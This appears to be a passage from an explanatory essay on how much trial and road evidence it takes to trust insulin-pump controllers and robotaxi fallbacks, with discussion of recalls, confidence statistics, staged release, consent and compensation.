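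Some trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review harms during the trial and can recommend stopping it. The registry entry for Kovatchev's trial, as copied by trials.co, lists no such committee. That is defensible for supervised 20-hour sessions. But the trial's protocol, *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* (Kovatchev, Oliveri and Brown, 2023), lists Kovatchev as the sponsor, so a developer of the system was also responsible for the study. An outside committee matters more when a trial lasts for months.

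A stopping rule specifies in advance which harms will pause or end the trial, so that researchers who hope for a good result don't have to decide while it is running. Suppose the rule is to stop after the first severe low. Fifteen people using a controller for 20 hours each give 12.5 days of use. If the controller causes a severe low once in ten days of use, the rule has a 71% chance of ending the trial. If it causes one in 1,000 days, the chance is about 1%, so the trial will almost certainly finish without a severe low.

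### Faults too rare for a small trial

The table applies the same calculation to the Virginia trials. It assumes that a fault occurs at random, and its last two rows use planned numbers. UVA Health's *Fully Closed Loop Study for Adults ages 18 and up* gives the length of the four-month trial, and Close Concerns gives its size.

| Trial | Days of use | Chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 days | Once in 100,000 days |
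|---|---|---|---|
| 15 adults, 20 hours | 12.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 6 adults, one week | 42 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 34 people, one week | 238 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 50 adults, four weeks | 1,400 | 75% | 1.4% |
| 22 adults, four months | 2,700 | 93% | 2.7% |

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 days of use would probably not appear in any of these trials, but it would occur about once a day among 100,000 customers.

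Swenson calls the neural-network system safe in the announcement of the 2024 trial, but 12.5 days of use can't establish that. Even if the network had caused a serious event every four days on average, the trial would still have had about a 4% chance of recording none. Rodrigues and colleagues found no increase in serious harm in any of their seven trials, but they warn that the trials were small and short.

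An average can also hide a patient who spends much longer below range than the others. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for simulated patients. Fifteen people who each spend 1.88% of the time below range have almost the same average as fourteen who spend 1% and one who spends 14%, which is almost three of the 20 hours.

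### A faulty alarm speaker that stopped the insulin

Tandem's t:slim X2 pump has a speaker for its alarms and checks it electrically. AdaptHealth's *Urgent medical device Correction Tandem Malfunction 16 speaker t slim X2* (2025) explains that the pump reports "Malfunction 16" if the current is outside the expected range. The pump then stops delivering insulin and loses contact with the glucose sensor. A wiring fault in some versions of the speaker made this happen more often.

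By 7 August 2025, Tandem had confirmed 700 adverse events (high blood sugar or a need for medical help) and 59 injuries. Nobody had died. The FDA placed the recall in its most serious class. Tandem didn't say how many pumps had the faulty speaker, so outsiders can't work out how often it failed.

A person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become seriously ill within hours, so stopping a pump is not a safe fallback in the way parking a car usually is. There is a reason to stop a pump that can't sound an alarm, since its user might sleep through a dangerous low, but continuing at the preset rate and alerting the user in other ways might have been safer, at least while glucose was high. Tandem responded with a software update that detects speaker failure earlier and adds persistent vibration alerts.

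FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* told users that they could keep wearing an affected pump until it failed, with a second method of insulin delivery ready. It also advised them to turn on notifications in Tandem's phone app and to use the sensor maker's app for glucose alarms. The sensor maker's app is the stronger backup because it doesn't rely on the pump.

Two months later, Tandem had to correct a similar self-check in another pump, the Mobi, which users operate from a smartphone, as MedTech Dive notes. The Mobi tests the motor that makes it vibrate, and its software sometimes reported a failure when the motor was fine. This false activation stopped the insulin and cut the pump's connection to both the sensor and the phone app, so the user also lost their other source of warnings. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025, according to the FDA's notice on the Mobi.

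Some Omnipod 5 insulin pumps, which are worn on the skin, had a small tear in the internal tubing that let insulin leak inside the device, sometimes without triggering an alarm. By 17 April 2026, the maker, Insulet, had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* warned users not to rely only on alarms.

### How far the trials protect later users

These faults were in pumps and their alarms, not in a neural network, but a learned controller would depend on the same parts. Small trials were unlikely to reveal them. RegDataLab (2025) lists 17,745 pumps in the Mobi recall, so the four serious injuries are about one per 4,400 pumps. Even if the 34 people in the AIDANET trial had worn such pumps for as long as Tandem's customers had, the chance of such an injury among them would have been below 1%.

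Participants in a supervised hotel trial also have a backup that customers lack, because staff can notice that a pump has stopped and hand the patient a syringe. A customer whose pump stops at 2 a.m. may be asleep and alone, so the same fault can do much more harm than the trial measured.

Manufacturers also change their products after the trials. In February 2025, Tandem found that a new version of its software misread glucose trends when the sensor lost contact while glucose was above 255 mg/dL, and could deliver too much or too little insulin. The day after starting the recall, Tandem began phoning customers and told them to turn off Control-IQ+, which left the pump delivering insulin at the preset rate. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists 85 affected Mobi pumps, so few Mobi users were exposed when the correction came.

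After a device is sold, patients are protected mainly by injury reports, recalls and letters to customers. These can correct faults that no trial would have found, but often only after people have been harmed, and the manufacturer may need more than one attempt to explain the danger. On 12 March 2026, Insulet wrote to Omnipod users about a leak in some batches. Four weeks later, it had to add more batches and clarify that users might not be able to detect the leak.

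Unlike a pedestrian near a robotaxi, these users chose the device and benefit from it. In the 36-person trial, the typical time below range was 1.6% with automated delivery and 3.5% with a pump and sensor without automation, a difference of about 27 minutes a day. Many patients would reasonably accept a small risk of pump failure for that benefit, but their consent to treatment didn't extend to testing whether the device's speaker worked.

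A pen or syringe is the only backup that covers all these faults, because it shares no wiring, tubing or software with the pump. The user still has to notice the fault, and in the t:slim X2 the part that failed was the speaker meant to sound the alarm.

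## How much live use it takes to trust a backup, and who bears the risk

The pump faults appeared only after tens of thousands of people were using the pumps. Engineers can calculate beforehand how much use it takes to reveal a fault of a given rarity, and it is usually far more than a trial can provide.

Let p be the chance that a backup fails on a demand. If the demands are independent, the backup gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, a tester finds the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

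(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a backup handles 3,000 demands without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A backup that failed an average of once in 1,000 demands would be expected to fail three times during the test, so a backup has to be much better than that to have a good chance of passing with no failures.

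| True failure rate | Failures expected in 3,000 demands | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

A test that permits one failure needs about 4,700 demands, and one that permits two needs about 6,300. The tester has to choose how many failures to permit before the test starts, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad backup extra chances to pass.

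Few backups have a record this long. Auto GCAS, the F-16 system, has saved 12 aircraft. Even if it had worked every time it was needed, 12 successes alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Showing through use that it works 98% of the time would take about 150 successes in a row.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Someone also has to judge whether the backup acted correctly each time. If a monitor brakes and the car stops safely, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how analysts can use data recorded just before an intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The accuracy of the reconstruction depends on the model used, particularly its assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted.

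Salako and Muhammad also show why a log should separate missed activations from false ones, since combining them can lead to a more optimistic conclusion. In one of their cases, an assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can regain 95% confidence after enough further clean decisions, but an assessor who also knows the type of failure can't, because the assumptions allow that adequate software may almost never fail in that way.

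### How many miles it takes

By the rule of three, showing that an event happens less than once per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles of driving without one. Waymo would need 75 weeks to drive that far at the four million miles a week it reported in February 2026. Showing that cars drag pedestrians less often than Cruise estimated would take 30 million to 300 million miles without such an event.

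Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US policy research organisation, did this calculation for driving in general in *Driving to Safety*. They used US rates for 2013, including 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table gives their distances and the time a fleet would need to drive them at four million miles a week.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
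| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles (69 weeks) | 3.9 million (1 week) | 1.6 million (3 days) |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion (42 years) | 125 million (31 weeks) | 51 million (13 weeks) |
| Show that a rate 20% below the human one is lower | 11 billion (over 50 years) | 161 million (40 weeks) | 65 million (16 weeks) |

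The third row assumes a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The second row depends on the number of failures, because estimating a rate to within a fraction δ takes about (1.96/δ)² of them. For δ = 20%, that is about 96 failures, or 96 deaths if the rate being measured is a death rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before release. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). One company can now drive some of the distances in the table, but Waymo did so by carrying paying passengers through cities, so the conclusion about testing before release still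 stands.

Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271 million miles, that implies about 182 such crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. The company's figures also imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is too few for a precise rate, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse deaths separately.

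The human figures are uncertain too. Clubic reports that Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes by 32% to allow for crashes that drivers don't report. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics object to comparing new cars full of sensors with a human average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. That objection matters more for judging whether the driving software accounts for the difference in crashes than for judging whether a street is safer with these cars on it.

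Deaths also have to be counted the same way for Waymo and for human drivers. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who rear-ended a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The human rate of 1.09 includes every road death, whoever was at fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one even if Waymo's car did nothing wrong.

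### What a software update does to the count

Strictly, the rule of three applies to one version of the software. If a company driving four million miles a week released a new version every six weeks, each version would cover only 24 million miles, far short of 300 million. Even with no deaths, that would only show a death rate below 12.5 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 11 times the human rate.

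An update that changes only a small part of the software can be dangerous, even if discarding all the old evidence because of it seems excessive. For example, a new prediction model made Waymo's cars drive past school buses. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if this behaviour was new, different software had driven the earlier miles, so they were a poor guide to safety around school buses. Waymo's recall report supports him on this point.

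*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives partial credit to evidence gathered under earlier conditions. In its example, a car has driven through a winter without failure and now faces summer in the same city. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 failure-free summer ones. More winter driving eventually adds almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about whether the seasons are comparable. The example assumes that the car's software stays the same, and the researchers leave updates to future work.

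The main controller and its backup may fail together, so testing them separately and multiplying their failure rates may give the wrong failure rate for the pair. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, add that a safety monitor's effectiveness can only be measured for the particular car it protects. The main controller's mistakes determine which situations the backup has to handle, so updating the main controller can make an unchanged backup less reliable.

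### Building confidence in stages

Bishop and colleagues propose calculating the chance that a system will get through the next period without an accident, which is a more modest goal than estimating a failure rate for its whole life.

The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no fault capable of causing an accident. Suppose that it has operated safely for some time and will now operate for k times as long. If it does have a fault, let x be the chance that it would have survived the first period anyway. The probability that the next period is also free of accidents is then:

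(P + (1 − P) × xᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. That value is in the middle of the range, because a very faulty system would probably have failed already and a nearly perfect one is unlikely to fail soon. With P = 0.82 and k = 1, the value is x = 0.475 and the result is 95%.

The table shows how far ahead an assessor can be 95% confident after one year without an accident. The growing fleet starts with no vehicles and adds the same number every month.

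| Confidence beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Fixed fleet | Growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 90% | 3 years | 1 year |
| 92% | 5 years | 17 months |
| 95% | 100 years | 9 years |

A safe record supports confidence over a shorter period when the fleet is growing, because each new month contains more driving than the last. The bottom row also shows a limit of the method, because an assessor who starts out 95% sure can be 95% sure of the next century, but had almost all of that confidence before the first year began.

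Bishop and colleagues give an example of a cautious start. An assessor is 80% confident that a car is safe enough and wants 90% confidence in each next step. Each step can then include three times as much driving as has already been done. One car drives for a month, then three cars drive for a month, then nine. The total is now 13 vehicle-months, which justifies another 39, or a little over four months for the nine cars. At each step there may still be a 10% chance of an accident, and whether the people on those roads should accept that risk can't be settled by mathematics.

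Aviation offers a precedent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that perhaps 1,000 test flights can't justify confidence in the hundred million or more flights that an aircraft type may eventually make, but they can help justify operating a small fleet for six months. If that fleet operates safely, its record helps justify operating a larger one for the next six months.

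The method works best for machines that do a fixed job in a controlled place, such as lorries in a mine. It assumes that neither the machine nor its surroundings change. A single accident destroys the confidence built up so far. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues recommend this version only for the early period. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) also notes that strong confidence that a system is very safe requires some evidence besides a record of safe operation.

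That other evidence can save a lot of driving. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation in which 90% prior confidence that a car is 100 times safer than the target reduces the clean miles needed from 275 million to 69 million, but the developer then has to justify the 90%.

### Why early users carry more uncertainty

If a car drives one million miles without a death, the rule of three can be used to rule out only death rates above 300 per 100 million miles, about 275 times the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, that limit falls to three per 100 million miles. Even if the car was equally safe throughout, its first passengers had much less evidence of its safety than later ones.

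Early users often face a higher actual risk as well, because their accidents reveal the faults that engineers then fix. Uber removed the delay before emergency braking after its car killed Elaine Herzberg, and Cruise changed its fallback rule after its car dragged a woman along the street. Both changes reduced the risk to people who later crossed in front of the updated cars.

Releasing a system in stages exposes fewer people to an undiscovered fault, but those who encounter the first ten cars still face the same risk per mile. To lower that risk, the company has to find the fault some other way, or limit the harm by running the cars slowly or keeping a trained person at the wheel.

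### Ways to test with fewer people exposed

Simulation puts nobody at risk and can repeat a rare event thousands of times. It works well for finding mistakes in situations that engineers can describe, and for checking whether a fix works. But it can't reveal a cause of failure that its makers left out, such as the broken pump omitted from the simulation of diabetes patients. If a simulator omits a sensor fault that causes a serious crash every 50 million real miles, a car could complete ten billion simulated miles without a serious crash and still have at least one per 50 million miles on real roads.

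A developer can also run the software silently while a human drives, so that it computes commands but the car doesn't carry them out. This works very well for counting false activations. If the software would have braked hard and the human drove on without trouble, the braking was probably unnecessary, and nobody has to guess what would have happened without it. Silent running is less useful for finding missed activations, because a competent driver slows down before most dangers become emergencies. It also can't show what would happen after the software took over, since other road users react to what the human does.

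Fault injection means causing failures on purpose, for example by unplugging a sensor, to see whether the backup responds. It produces demands, the occasions when the backup is needed, much faster than live use does. If a real demand occurs once in 10,000 hours, gathering 3,000 takes 30 million hours of operation, while engineers who stage 100 a day need only a month. But the resulting failure rate applies only to the kinds of fault they staged. Cruise's engineers, for example, could have injected sensor faults for months without thinking of a person lying under the car. Bishop and colleagues stress that test demands must resemble those in later use, so summer driving, for instance, is poor evidence about winter.

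Tests on a closed track use real brakes, tyres and sensors, which simulators imitate imperfectly. They can show whether a car stops in the distance its software assumes, and engineers can use dummies to test collisions that would be unacceptable on a street. But engineers can stage only a few scenes on a track, and the people there know they are in a test.

Of these methods, only staged release puts the backup in control among ordinary users and in ordinary surroundings. It can reveal problems nobody imagined if they are fairly common, but it is poor at revealing problems that arise at large scale. Waymo's requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights worked well when its fleet was small but caused a backlog when the fleet was large. A company can partly make up for this by simulating the large fleet, much as stock exchanges simulate trading halts they have never had to use.

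These methods work best in order of increasing exposure, with the amount of harm that will halt each stage set in advance, as in the stopping rules of clinical trials. Some uncertainty will remain. Kalra and Paddock also recommend simulation, scenario tests and pilot projects, but still expect that nobody will be able to establish a car's safety with certainty before the public uses it.

### The case for releasing early

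Waiting for more certainty about automated cars has a downside, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares policies in 500 possible futures. In one example, carmakers start selling automated cars in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and the cars become about 90% safer by 2035. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. By 2070 in the model, the early release saves 1.1 million lives and the late release saves 580,000. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 futures.

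Most of the benefit comes from the later, much safer cars. If cars that are 10% safer did 5% of all driving, they would prevent about 185 of the 37,000 annual US road deaths. The argument for starting early therefore depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. That is plausible for learned controllers, which need examples of rare events. But if simulation and supervised driving could produce the same improvement, a short delay would cause far fewer deaths than the model predicts.

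It is also very hard to know when a car has become 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that showing such a difference in deaths would take about 51 billion miles, or almost 250 years at four million miles a week. A regulator who adopted the early policy would have to rely on injuries, minor crashes and simulation, and might approve a car that was worse than human drivers. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure this.

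Kalra says the right time to release automated cars is probably somewhere between when they are slightly better than the average driver and when they are nearly perfect, because a public backlash against an early crash could stop the whole industry. RAND discloses that her husband co-founded Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work, though the model's assumptions deserve more scrutiny than this connection.

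### When the average improves but some people lose

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues against judging safety by the average alone. It gives the example of a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people used to die each year, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would now die, including 40 pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10, while pedestrians would face twice the risk, partly for the benefit of people in cars.

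A backup can shift risk in the same way. When a robotaxi can't handle a situation and stops in its lane, stopping protects its passengers and the people directly in front of it, but it may delay an ambulance on its way to someone else. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured anyone, but a crash rate would leave out such injuries.

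Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of the 74 incidents were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district where companies continued to test. A cluster there isn't surprising, because the district has some of the busiest emergency services in the country, but that is also a good reason to test somewhere else first.

One proposal is to treat safety as a set of limits a system must meet, such as a maximum risk for pedestrians, as well as reducing total harm. A strict version could block a technology that saves thousands of lives because it makes one small group slightly less safe. Waymo's figures suggest that this conflict is often avoidable. The company reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so its better average doesn't seem to come from making these groups less safe.

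Results in one city can still differ from the average. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers but 4% more in Austin, according to Clubic. The study covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, so the Austin result may be based on little driving. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

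### Consent on a public road

A pedestrian can't opt out of meeting a robotaxi the way a patient can decline to join an insulin trial. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that introducing a technology with little operating history is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. He doesn't think individual informed consent can work for such experiments, because nobody can identify everyone who might be affected, each of them could veto something that benefits many others, and the developer often doesn't know the risks well enough to explain them.

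He suggests 16 conditions instead. Developers should first learn about the risks by every other reasonable means, then expand the experiment gradually, monitor the results and be willing to stop. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. Because a majority might approve a risk that falls on a minority, the people exposed should also be informed, have a say in how the experiment runs and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people should get extra protection or a particular share of the benefits.

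By these standards, the insulin trials did well and Uber's test in Arizona did badly, since the state required no application and Herzberg had no way to know about the test. The condition that people can withdraw is the hardest to meet on a road. The nearest equivalent is for a community to withdraw for its members, as the Austin school district tried to do when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while school buses were running.

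Waymo had a real argument for refusing to pause. If a pause had removed 100,000 miles of driving a week and average human drivers had replaced all of it, there would have been about 0.3 more injury crashes a week by Waymo's figures, or one every three weeks. But the cars had a known fault that put children at risk, and children gain little from robotaxis and can't agree to the risk. Koopman adds that, short of a full pause, Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used the apps that track school buses to avoid them. Either would have kept most of the benefit, so the refusal is hard to justify by arguing that robotaxis save lives.

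A company that weighs such a risk alone is judging its own product. Koopman suggests that outsiders should help decide when to take cars off the road, and that states could adapt the penalty points they give human drivers so that repeated violations lead to a suspension.

### Compensation

Van de Poel's last condition is that harm should be reversible or, if it is not, that the people harmed should be compensated. In the cases described earlier, compensation depended on negotiation after the event, as with the $8 million Cruise's victim received.

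A developer could set money aside for collisions. If one as bad as Cruise's happened once every 10 million miles and cost $8 million, the reserve would have to grow by 80 cents a mile. If it happened once every 100 million miles, the figure would be eight cents. This would give the company a reason to reduce the risk, and customers would pay for part of the danger their rides create for others. Kalra and Paddock suggest that developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability in pilot projects. That could make early trials easier to start, but a developer that pays only part of the damage has less reason to prevent it.

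Even generous compensation can't restore a life, and an injured person may struggle to claim it if the company holds back evidence, as Cruise did with regulators.

### What road-vehicle rules require of fallback tests

Koopman and Widen say the US federal motor vehicle safety standards test specific features, mostly of conventional vehicles rather than automated driving. The standard for automatic emergency braking is a partial exception, since it tests for both missed and false activations. Otherwise, NHTSA generally steps in when it can link a defect to a pattern of incidents, and by then people may already have been hurt.

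Under UL 4600, an industry standard for autonomous vehicles, a developer sets out a structured argument that its vehicle is acceptably safe and keeps checking that argument against experience on the road. Koopman and Widen note that the developer also defines what "safe" means, so the quality of the argument depends heavily on who reviews it.

The UN's lane-keeping regulation sets timing and braking limits for the fallback itself, which an inspector can check on a track. The UN's draft rules for driverless vehicles, which are not yet in force, combine several kinds of test with monitoring after release, so they come closest to what is statistically needed.

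Koopman would like new federal road tests for situations such as school buses, red lights and railway crossings. He accepts that a road test can't prove a car safe, but thinks it would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and make recalls easier to justify. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% confidence limit, a car that stopped for a school bus in all 20 test runs might still drive past up to one bus in seven.
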